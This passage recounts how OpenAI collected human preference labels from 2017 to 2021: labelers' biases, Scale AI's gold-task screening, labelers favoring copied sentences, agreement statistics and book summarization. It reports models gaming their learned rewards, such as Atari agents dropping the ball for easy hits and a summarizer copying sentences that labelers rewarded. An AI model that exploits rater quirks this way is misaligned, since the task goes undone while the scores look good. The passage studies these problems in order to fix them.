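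Labelers' habits mattered more than accidents in some games. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on only one of the nine games, Beamrider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In several cases across the two projects, labelers rewarded something that the score did not, or not in the same way:

| Task | What labelers rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a simulated robot (2017) | Standing upright, as instructed | Better than with synthetic labels |
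| Enduro (2017) | Any progress toward passing a car | Better than training on the real score |
| Breakout and Pong (2018) | Hitting the ball | Sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart |
| Montezuma's Revenge (2018) | Staying alive | A passive player |

Labelers' habit of rewarding partial progress helped in 2017 but did harm in 2018. Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that a labeler preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The labeler meant to encourage exploration, but this preference trapped the player in repetitive behavior. The results for Breakout and Pong fit what Reidsma and Carletta had found about consistent bias.

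Some of these habits may have come from the researchers' instructions. In 2017, the researchers told Atari contractors that a clip in which the player dies is "definitely bad", but the score in Montezuma's Revenge does not penalize death. If Ibarz and colleagues reused that instruction, a measure based on the score would count some labelers' answers as mistakes even though they had followed it.

### Making labeling time go further

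Both teams tried to get more out of each label by choosing which new pairs of clips to label, whereas Sheng and colleagues had chosen which items to relabel. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent labelers the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from selecting pairs and went back to choosing them at random.

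Demonstrations helped more. An expert game tester recorded each game three to nine times, and the systems began by imitating these recordings. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The team also generated up to 1,000 extra labels per game without a labeler, by pairing the system's early clips with the expert's and always marking the expert's as better. These labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert did not tunnel behind the wall, which is the best strategy. The expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points, but learning from comparisons as well allowed the system to win easily.

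### Did OpenAI try Mechanical Turk first?

Neither paper names a hiring platform. OpenAI seems to have managed its contractors directly, given the spreadsheet of time slots and the Slack contact. Christiano and colleagues thank four of the contractors by name, and OpenAI built its own web app for collecting feedback, which it released with *Gathering human feedback*. This looks more like direct hiring than an open marketplace, although OpenAI could have found the contractors through a platform.

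A forum discussion of OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, comes closest to suggesting that OpenAI had tried Mechanical Turk earlier. One contributor writes that the team hired a few contractors "rather than having MTurk workers compare between summaries". The contributor may only be contrasting OpenAI with common practice, since another says other researchers use Mechanical Turk because they lack time and money. Neither says that OpenAI had tried Mechanical Turk and failed.

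When Amodei described the method to Wiblin in July 2017, he spoke only of "a human" who compares clips. Christiano's account to TIME doesn't mention recruiting labelers. OpenAI may have tried Mechanical Turk without success before 2019, but any such trial is undocumented. Anthropic later recruited labelers through Mechanical Turk.

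## 2019: Scale's freelancers and the summaries that copied

In 2019, OpenAI moved from games to text and bought its labels from an outside company. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The continuations worked well with few labels. The summaries mostly copied sentences from the source, and labelers preferred them to summaries written by people.

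The supplier, Scale AI, was three years old and labeled images for big customers that made self-driving cars. Bloomberg, in *Silicon Valley's latest unicorn is run by a 22-year-old* (2019), reported that Scale used about 30,000 contract workers. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would not say exactly where they worked or how much they earned, only that their pay fell between the 60th and 70th percentiles of local wages. OpenAI had less direct contact with its labelers than in 2017, because its software sent items to Scale and received choices back.

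### Short instructions and four options

The instructions for each task were a few lines long. For the happy continuations, labelers had to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For summaries, the instructions described a good one as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the text or, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word. The instructions did not mention copying or explain how to weigh a missing point against a small mistake.

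The authors also supplied 50 to 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Labelers learned from these examples too, so the written instructions did not fully define the task.

Each item had four options, and the labeler picked the best one. Reading a post takes time, and with four summaries instead of two, the labeler gets more use out of each reading. The formula for two options extends naturally to four:

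P(labeler picks option b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

Four equal scores give each option a 25% chance. An option that leads three equal rivals by one point has a 48% chance.

Five thousand labels were enough for each continuation task, and models trained on 20,000 did no better. Labelers preferred the 5,000-label models' text to the starting model's 88% of the time on the happiness task and 86% on the description task. The main summarization models used 60,000 labels each.

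### Labels within half an hour

OpenAI used online collection for its main summarization models, as it had for games. This time, the software set a target for how many labels it needed at each point, where t is the fraction of training completed:

labels needed = initial labels + (total labels − initial labels) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

Under this schedule, 44% of the later labels had to arrive in the first quarter of training and 75% by the halfway point. If labels fell behind, training paused. This kept the reward model from becoming outdated, as had happened in 2017, but it meant that slow labelers could delay the whole experiment.

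Scale AI wrote in *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) that OpenAI needed answers in less than 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, over a few days. If a labeler needs one minute to read a post and choose between four summaries, that rate takes about 83 people working at once.

Scale normally gave each item to several people, either separately or one after another. It also held back finished batches while it learned more about the labelers, then relabeled doubtful items. Both checks took too long for OpenAI, so Scale returned each answer after one person had labeled the item, except for the 5% of items that OpenAI sent to five labelers each to measure agreement.

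### How Scale made gold tasks without an answer key

Scale already used gold tasks, which its in-house quality team usually created by hand. Creating them for OpenAI's new experiments would have delayed the experiments, and the tasks were so subjective that the team struggled to find items with a certain answer. CrowdFlower's automated method from 2011 required items with known answers, which these tasks lacked, so Scale used consensus instead.

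A small group of trusted labelers first learned the task from OpenAI's description. Scale then gave several of them the same items, all written by the starting model. When almost all of them chose the same option, the item became a gold task with that option as the correct answer. Freelancers could join the project only after Scale had enough gold tasks.

Scale mixed gold tasks into the freelancers' ordinary work and kept a running estimate of how reliable each person was. At first, everyone received gold tasks at a fixed rate, and the system was slow to detect when a good labeler had a bad day. Scale then began giving labelers more gold tasks as soon as their quality seemed to dip. It removed freelancers who did poorly on them.

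Scale AI claimed it could use gold tasks to guarantee that customers never received answers from labelers below its quality threshold. But Ziegler and colleagues reported that by the time the system identified a poor worker, some of that worker's answers might already have reached OpenAI and been used to train the reward model. Both accounts can be true if a labeler passes the early gold tasks and gets careless later.

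Scale's software also raised an alert when agreement between labelers, the number of labels per hour or the average time per item left the expected range. Staff audited labelers close to the cutoff to find good workers the system had removed and bad ones it had kept. According to Scale AI, workers also relabeled a small sample every day so that their labels could be compared with those of OpenAI's researchers. Ziegler and colleagues say that Scale made this comparison only sometimes.

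This checking required extra work that OpenAI's label counts leave out, namely answers to gold tasks and everything Scale discarded from poor workers. In a short experiment, this work could easily exceed the labels OpenAI used, so "5,000 labels" understates the human effort behind a continuation task. The difference was modest in longer runs.

### The longest option

The system worked well until the task on vivid description. Then an audit showed a dip in quality, and labelers were spending less time on each item. The most descriptive of the four options was very often the longest. A labeler who always picked the longest text could pass the gold tasks without reading anything, and Scale AI noted that this paid far better than honest work. Scale doesn't describe its pay scheme, but faster labelers apparently earned more.

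To fix this, Scale added gold tasks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pass mark is 70% and the longest option is right on 80 of 100 gold tasks. Someone who always picks it scores 80% and stays. After Scale adds 60 tasks in which a shorter option is right, the same person scores 80 out of 160, or 50%, and has to leave. A careful labeler's score should hardly change. Scale's problem was a version of one that Le and colleagues studied in 2010.

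Gold tasks chosen by consensus also tend to be easy. Suppose trusted labelers each pick the best option 90% of the time on the easy half of the items and 50% of the time on the hard half. If Scale AI required five of them to agree, 59% of the easy items would become gold tasks but only 3% of the hard ones, so about 95% of the gold tasks would be easy. Scale AI acknowledged that its gold tasks did not represent the original items. It accepted this because it wanted to remove dishonest and unqualified labelers while leaving the others free to express their own preferences. A labeler who did well on obvious cases and guessed on difficult ones could therefore stay.

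### Labelers preferred copied sentences

OpenAI tested its summarization models by having three labelers vote on each of 1,024 posts or articles. Its researchers also checked 30 summaries from each dataset for false statements.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labelers preferred the trained model to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
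| Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Labelers preferred the trained model to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Authors judged the trained model's summary accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Authors judged the starting model's summary accurate | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Labelers judged the model's summaries far better than human-written ones and slightly worse than the source text's first three sentences. These labelers came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, so their judgments could show only that the model had learned what they liked. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this kind of evaluation is "perilous" because it rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

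The model began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but did so only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The starting model also skipped greetings, so it may not have learned this from labelers.

The authors offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers were instructed to penalize false statements but not copied ones. The starting model occasionally copied sentences, and these were true, so labelers preferred them and training made copying more common. Models that paraphrased were less accurate. One model, trained first on human-written summaries and then on labelers' choices, copied whole sentences in only 6% of cases on Reddit posts, but the authors judged just 11 of its 30 summaries accurate.

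Labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, and accuracy does not explain why. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says its authors disagreed with the labelers and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The paper's second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast and followed a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler can check whether a sentence appears in the source much faster than whether a paraphrase is fair. This second explanation is a guess based on the votes, since the paper reports no interviews with labelers and no timings for this task.

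For news articles, later evidence weakens the second explanation. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that their own, more closely trained labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries probably came from highlights that news sites write for people who have already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable.

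Length also affected the ratings. On a seven-point scale, an article's first three sentences scored 6.23 and the human-written summaries 5.54, but the first three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length shrank the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14. Labelers in 2019 may also have rewarded length, though Ziegler and colleagues did not test for it.

On Reddit posts, the evidence better fits the explanation that labelers took a shortcut. The 2019 labelers chose the first three sentences over the human-written summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers. But the 2020 team also filtered the Reddit data for quality and length, so the labelers were not the only difference.

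### Could gold tasks have caught the copying?

Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to notice and penalize the labelers' shortcut of favoring copied sentences because online collection made quality control harder. More time might not have been enough, though this is an inference from how the system worked, since neither OpenAI nor Scale reports whether trusted labelers also favored copied sentences.

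A gold task measures how well a freelancer agrees with trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers also looked for copied sentences, freelancers were marked correct for favoring copying. Screening with these tasks would then have kept freelancers who used the shortcut and removed some who read more carefully. An alert for low agreement would not have helped, because people who follow the same rule agree more often.

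Careful trusted labelers would have solved only part of this problem. Most of the starting model's paraphrases were false, so a careful reader would often choose the copied summary too. A gold task exposes the shortcut only if it pairs a copied sentence that misses the point with an accurate paraphrase that captures it. The starting model seldom wrote such paraphrases. If someone had suspected the shortcut, Scale could have taken them from the human-written summaries, much as it added counterexamples for length.

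The gold tasks also became easier to recognize. They came from the starting model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that these tasks stopped looking like the real items as training changed the model's writing. By OpenAI's count, copied sentences made up about 4% of the starting model's Reddit summaries and 71% of the trained model's. Labelers could have learned, perhaps without noticing, that items full of copied sentences were never tests.

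The sample that OpenAI's researchers labeled had the best chance of revealing the problem, because its answers came from outside Scale. But it would have done so only if it included cases in which the copied summary was worse.

### Agreement figures that appear twice

After the project, two authors labeled 100 items from each of two tasks that five labelers had already answered. All the options came from the starting model. An appendix gives the agreement rates, and the corrected figures here adjust for the 25% agreement expected from random choice.

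| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Corrected for chance | Reddit summaries | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 0.17 | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 0.25 | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 0.49 | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 |

The body of the paper says that authors agreed with labelers 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries, but the appendix gives these as the rates of agreement between two labelers. The appendix is more likely to be right. It reports smaller margins of error for these two figures, which fits agreement between labelers because many more items had answers from several labelers than from an author.

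If labelers and authors looked for the same best answer, and labelers simply missed it more often and then guessed, corrected agreement between an author and a labeler should equal the square root of the product of the other two corrected figures. For happy continuations, this predicts a raw agreement of 47%, close to the 44% in the appendix. For Reddit summaries, it predicts 52%, but authors and labelers agreed only 38% of the time. Carelessness alone would not produce such a large gap, which suggests that the labelers shared a standard of their own.

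If the body of the paper is right and the appendix has the two rows swapped, the gap is in happy continuations rather than Reddit summaries, and nobody reported a shared shortcut for happy continuations. The estimate is rough in either case because it rests on 100 items per task and assumes every item has one best answer. It also covers only the starting model's outputs, which contained few copied sentences.

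Two authors who tried to apply the same standard disagreed on almost 40% of items, which made it hard for Scale to tell honest labelers from people who were guessing.

### Why OpenAI dropped ratings from 1 to 10

In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. Ratings can provide more information than choosing between outputs, because they also show how much better one output is. Ziegler and colleagues dropped ratings mainly because they could not tell which labelers were rating well.

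Two good labelers can rank outputs identically and still give them different scores. If one gives three summaries 4, 5 and 7 and the other gives them 7, 8 and 9, the team has to rescale the scores before comparing the labelers. Real scores are noisier. Labelers also gave many outputs the same few scores, and when most right answers are 7 or 8, someone who always enters 7 or 8 looks reliable.

The scores also drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the model's new outputs, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choosing the best of four avoids this problem, because a labeler who becomes stricter about all four options can still choose the same one. But labelers can still change what they look for, such as by giving more weight to copied sentences.

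### Describing a problem instead of choosing a winner

A labeler may be able to say whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but often all four summaries had some fault, and the labeler had to decide which fault was worst. Honest people, including the authors, did this inconsistently. More labels per item would average out some of the noise, but Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this would solve the practical difficulties.

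"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two labelers might disagree about the biggest problem but still accept that the other had found a real one. This would raise agreement and make careless work easier to spot, but the paper does not test it. Writing a criticism also takes longer than clicking, and the developers would have to turn it into something a reward model can learn from.

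The ambiguity also affected the authors' own checks. They regularly labeled results during the project because they trusted themselves to label honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing their judgments of their own models. They reported only the accuracy check on 30 summaries per dataset.

### The case for collecting labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality limited their results, and that online collection had made the data worse. They often discovered drops in quality only after training had finished, sometimes well after. Online collection also complicated the software, because labeling, the reward model and the main model all ran together. A bug in one stopped the others, and the team often had to switch to offline training to find it.

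For summarization, the team had to keep collecting labels during training. When they trained models offline, using only 60,000 labels on the starting model's outputs, labelers preferred the online version's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) These labelers liked copying, so their preferences are weak evidence that the online summaries were better, but the team also found that the offline Reddit model often made false statements. For the continuation tasks, offline labels worked just as well.

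As a compromise, they proposed collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the main model trained. Labelers would have much longer to return each batch, so Scale could again hold work for inspection and give the same item to several people. Because labels are expensive, there would never be very many of them, and retraining the reward model on all of them each time would take little compute.

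The argument is plausible, but the project did not test it. The team had expected to need online collection, so even the offline experiments used Scale's fast system, and there were no labels from a slower process for comparison. Even working more slowly, labelers who shared a shortcut would have kept using it unless somebody compared their labels with an outside standard. OpenAI's next project moved to batches and, at the same time, began closely tracking agreement between labelers and researchers.

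### Labelers could not stop a broken run

In one experiment, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what labelers liked least. That alone would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the text stayed fluent.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model therefore quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening passage was. The authors were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

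Ziegler and colleagues wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt the production line, could have prevented this by letting any labeler stop the training. Their proposal implies that labelers saw the output while the run continued. The interface let a labeler choose one of four options, which didn't help when all four were explicit and the labeler needed to report the problem. Gold tasks and agreement rates could not have revealed the problem either, because they test labelers, and the labelers may have been answering correctly.

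The authors present the episode as a lesson about bugs and do not discuss how it affected the people who had to read the text.

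## 2020–2021: close contact with labelers in OpenAI's summarization work

In OpenAI's 2019 summarization work, labelers favored copied sentences, and the researchers noticed too late. In response, Stiennon and colleagues switched from online to batch label collection for the next summarization project and worked with labelers directly.

The researchers wanted the model to write summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgment, and they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Labelers were therefore supposed to choose the summaries the researchers would have chosen, and the team measured how well they did this by how often their choices matched the researchers' choices.

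### The researchers labeled first

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The 2019 instructions for summaries had been a few lines long. The new ones described six qualities, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, and whether it is clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style. They gave no rule for weighing one quality against another. Labelers would learn how to do this, according to the instructions, "through practice and feedback on our website."

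A separate task, in which labelers rated summaries on a seven-point scale, had stricter rules. A summary could score no higher than 5 for accuracy if it included any statement, however small, that wasn't in the post. The team found confusing points in a trial with a few labelers and wrote a list of answers to their common questions for later labelers.

Labelers hired from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge first went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. They learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, for some of these comparisons. OpenAI kept labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, but doesn't report the standard or how many people failed it.

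The researchers now supplied the answers used to check labelers, which had come from Scale's trusted labelers in 2019. A labeler who looked for copied sentences would have failed the check whenever the researchers preferred a paraphrase.

### Reading the summary before the post

Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean, which the team called a "naive interpretation." They then read the post and compared the summaries. Someone who already knows the story fills in gaps without noticing them, so this order exposed ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. It also suited the team's definition of quality, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read the post.

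The added step probably discouraged shortcuts too. Labelers could not check for copied sentences without the source, and they had to read the summary to write an interpretation of it. Kittur and colleagues had used questions about an article's content in a similar way in 2008.

Labelers then recorded their choice on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. People use such scales differently, which was one reason OpenAI had given up ratings from 1 to 10 in the previous project. This time, the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each labeler so that labels above it would agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average. They tested reward models on only these labels to decide which models to keep.

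The team had only one labeler judge each comparison in most cases. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool, which let the team calculate agreement between labelers and show them where they had disagreed. The researchers occasionally labeled items too, to measure how often each labeler agreed with them.

The researchers stayed in contact with labelers for the whole project. Labelers asked questions and argued over difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements in one-on-one video calls. OpenAI kept good labelers and dismissed the weakest. Its labeling website let labelers explain a choice or raise a concern about the question, which they could not do with the four buttons they had in 2019. The researchers relied on these explanations to check why labelers preferred the opening sentences of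 news articles.

### Batches and the check for labeler drift

Collecting comparisons in batches gave the team time for this close contact with labelers, since nobody had to return an answer within half an hour. The researchers trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using everything they had collected so far. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include in a batch and chose what seemed best at the time.

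A project that lasts this long risks labeler drift, a gradual change in the criteria labelers apply as new people join and experienced ones get used to the task. If labelers prefer a new model's summaries to the last one's, the model may have improved or the labelers' criteria may have changed.

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labelers' taste shifted over time by repeating one kind of comparison in most batches. Labelers chose between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries. If how often they preferred the model's summary changed from batch to batch, their taste had probably shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

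They give no figures for individual batches, and the check can miss many changes. With 400 such comparisons in a batch, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a shift of four points could be mistaken for noise. Two changes can also cancel each other out, for example if labelers become more tolerant of long summaries and less tolerant of small errors. But the check takes little effort and does not require anyone to know the right answers.

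### Agreement with researchers rose, and agreement among researchers did not

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2 of the time on summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, for which the researchers had labeled the most items. Researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4 of the time. The 2019 team also measured agreement on Reddit posts, but with four options per item instead of two, so the two teams' figures need correcting for chance before they can be compared.

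| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected for chance | 2020, better of two | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Agreement between labelers and researchers roughly tripled, while the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before. The second result is a crude control, because the researchers should also have agreed with each other more often if the items had simply become easier.

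The gain is smaller with less favorable figures, but it remains. Over the whole training set, which included harder comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% ± 3 of the time, or 0.46 after correction for chance. If the correct figure for agreement between labelers and authors in 2019 is the 46% in the main text of Ziegler and colleagues, rather than the 38% in their appendix, the starting point was 0.28.

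The comparison is still rough. Labelers in 2019 judged summaries by an untuned GPT-2, and most of those summaries were false. The 2020 summaries came from a larger model trained on posts and summaries that OpenAI had filtered for quality. Choosing the best of four is also a different task from choosing the better of two, and correcting for chance doesn't make the two tasks equally hard.

Leaving out ties probably raised the 2020 figures as well. As an invented example, suppose people agree on 85% of clear items and 50% of close ones, and a fifth of the items are close. Overall agreement is then 78%. If people mark half of the close items as ties, agreement on the remaining items is 81%. Corrected for chance, the rise is from 0.56 to 0.62. An effect of this size would explain only a small part of the increase.

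In 2020, agreement between labelers and researchers depended heavily on how difficult the comparison was. The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest items, where both summaries came from the same RL-trained model. The most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest items, where one summary came from an imitation model and the other was written by a human. On the same kinds of items, researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time.

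When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of their disagreements were therefore oversights that a colleague could point out. But people also tend to settle on a common answer after talking, and the 95% doesn't measure how often that answer was right. It also doesn't measure independent judgment, so it isn't comparable to the 73%.

### Little sign of the old shortcut

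The 2019 agreement figures suggested that labelers had a standard of their own. For 2020, the same calculation predicts about 71% agreement between labelers and researchers. The actual rate was 77%, so the 2020 figures don't suggest a separate standard.

The researchers also compared people's choices with those of simple rules. On the same set of summaries, always picking the one with more copying matched labelers' choices 58% of the time and researchers' choices 62% of the time, so labelers did not favor copying more than researchers did. Always picking the longer summary matched labelers 54% of the time and researchers 56%.

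OpenAI's final 6.7-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence. It copied slightly less after training on labelers' choices, with 46% of its word pairs appearing in the same order in the post, down from 49%. But it had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, and a model trained that way first had also copied little in 2019. That earlier training may have prevented the copying regardless of what the labelers preferred.

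Length remained a problem. The team asked labelers to make small improvements to existing summaries, then asked other people to choose between the two versions without knowing which was the original. These evaluators preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary and 76% when it shortened it. The additions may have been better edits than the cuts. But the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time when it was longer and 66% when it was shorter, a gap almost twice as wide as the evaluators'.

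### Why three votes added only five points

On the training items that enough people had labeled, individual labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If labelers' errors were independent, the expected figure for the majority would be 81%, so labelers may have shared some mistakes.

The formula also assumes that the researcher is always right, and dropping that assumption explains most of the shortfall. Suppose each item has a right answer, and labelers and researchers each find it 83% of the time, independently. Any two people then agree 72% of the time, as labelers did with each other in the training data. The majority of three labelers is right 92% of the time, but because the researcher is wrong on 17% of the items, the two agree only 78% of the time, very close to the observed 77%.

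Some items have no right answer. In one example, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. In one summary, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other summary is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. If people all agreed on 44% of items and picked at random on the rest, two people would again agree 72% of the time, but using a majority vote of three would not raise that rate.

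The actual gain of five points is closer to the gain expected from independent mistakes than to the gain expected from pure ambiguity. Another measurement supports this. On summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, groups of at least three labelers agreed with researchers 84% ± 3 of the time, compared with 78% for single labelers, while the formula predicts 87% for three. These results therefore give little evidence that labelers shared errors that researchers didn't make. The tests can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers both make, because they use the researchers' choices as the standard.

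Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more items. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, using the same budget to collect three labels for each of a third as many comparisons would have lowered accuracy by almost two points, before counting any gain from cleaner labels. The team did not test this.

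### Was it the contact?

The researchers credit their procedure as a whole with the high agreement, and the project gives no way to divide the credit. Between 2019 and 2020, OpenAI changed the following:

- how it hired labelers and what it paid them for
- the length and detail of the instructions
- the training, with the researchers' answers explained
- the website, the number of options and the interpretation written before reading the post
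- the time labelers had to answer
- the models and posts that supplied the summaries

The team never varied one of these while holding the others fixed. Some would be hard to separate even in an experiment, because discussing a disagreement takes longer than the half hour that online collection allowed.

Selection alone could explain much of the gain. Suppose that applicants' agreement with the researchers is spread evenly from 55% to 85% and averages 70%. If a perfect test removed everyone below 70%, the rest would average 77.5% without having learned anything. A real test sorts people less well, but OpenAI also continued to dismiss its weakest labelers, which would raise the average further.

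To show that labelers learned, the team could have compared the same people's agreement with researchers at the start and end of training. It had probably collected enough data for this but published no such figures. The drift check doesn't show learning either, because it tracked what labelers preferred and not whether they came to agree more with researchers. Its flat result could mean that later feedback changed little, or that feedback kept the labelers steady.

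### Weak labels were still worth having

The researchers tried filtering the training data, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but removing them made it worse. Excluding the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

This result fits Sheng and colleagues' 2008 finding about the value of labeling new items. Removing a quarter of the comparisons should lower the reward model's accuracy by about half a percentage point, so filtering helps only if the remaining labels are good enough to make up for that loss. Labels that agree with researchers 65% of the time still contain information, as long as their errors aren't all biased in the same direction. The result applies only to labelers who had passed the screening and kept their jobs, not to those who never read the text.

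Dismissing a weak labeler can make sense even when their existing labels are worth keeping. OpenAI paid by the hour, so it could spend the next hour's wages on someone better. The labels it had already paid for cost nothing more to use.

The training set took thousands of labeler hours and a significant amount of the researchers' time, which the team does not quantify. Every thousand labeler hours equals nearly a minute for each of the 65,000 comparisons, whereas labelers in 2017 spent a few seconds per answer.

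This expense kept the team from running an obvious control, in which it would have paid the same labelers to write good summaries for a model to imitate. Its imitation models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Part of the advantage of training on comparisons may therefore have come from careful labelers rather than from the method.

### Researchers as the standard

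Every step of this procedure brought labelers closer to the researchers' judgment, and Stiennon and colleagues doubted that this would be right for other tasks. They considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. Where people disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. They said people from affected groups should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

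That would require a different kind of screening. A test of agreement with researchers can't distinguish a careless applicant from a careful one with other values, so it rejects both. This may do little harm when the task is judging summaries of Reddit posts, but on political questions it would remove the disagreement that the team thought a project should include.

OpenAI ran an anonymous, voluntary survey to show who had supplied the labels, and 21 labelers answered. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 85% of respondents had at least an undergraduate degree.

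### Summarizing books with many of the same people

OpenAI used the procedure again for a task that takes far longer to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize novels of more than 100,000 words on average. Labelers took over 12 hours to read a book, so the team divided the work. A program split each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote or compared summaries for one step at a time.

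Many of the labelers for the 2021 paper had worked on the Reddit project. The paper thanks 42 people by name, 18 of whom also appear in the acknowledgments of the 2020 paper. OpenAI again paid the labelers by the hour and gave them extensive training materials, and it exchanged feedback with them over Slack.

Labelers also began to review each other's work. A second labeler often gave detailed comments on a finished task, and the first could reply. Labelers who worked from other people's summaries could comment on those too. Such comments suit writing tasks because a reviewer can point to an omitted event even though no single summary is correct. Being able to reply also protects a labeler when the reviewer is mistaken. The team doesn't report how often reviews led to changes, or whether they improved the work.

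Wu and colleagues also addressed length by instructing labelers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to pick the one that used its budget better. Length had explained about a third of the larger model's lead over an imitation model of the same size in the Reddit project, but it had an insignificant effect on judged quality in the book project. The instruction is a plausible cause of this difference, although the task and the models had also changed.

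For the final evaluation, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020 and had two labelers read each one in full. The two labelers agreed almost 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better, or about 0.60 after correction for chance. This figure measures agreement between labelers rather than with researchers, and these labelers knew the material unusually well.

Agreement was lower when labelers found their source text less coherent. At the higher levels, that text consisted of the model's own summaries, and labelers had to judge a new summary against it without consulting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider context makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Even a well-trained labeler could not catch this error from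 the passage alone.

The book project included the control that the Reddit project couldn't afford. The same trained labelers produced both demonstrations and comparisons for individual passages, and the team timed them. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison averaged 1.8 minutes, including reading time.

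A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. At the measured speeds, the mixed data would take about 1,400 hours of labeling and the demonstrations alone about 2,200. When both datasets were halved, the two approaches did about equally well, but the mixture would still take less labeling time.

The team also tried something close to a 2019 suggestion that labelers describe what is wrong with a summary. Labelers highlighted the places where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete. Training reward models on these highlights before training them on the comparisons did not improve the models. Wu and colleagues called this test very exploratory and remained enthusiastic about the idea.

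### Direct contact compared with an intermediary

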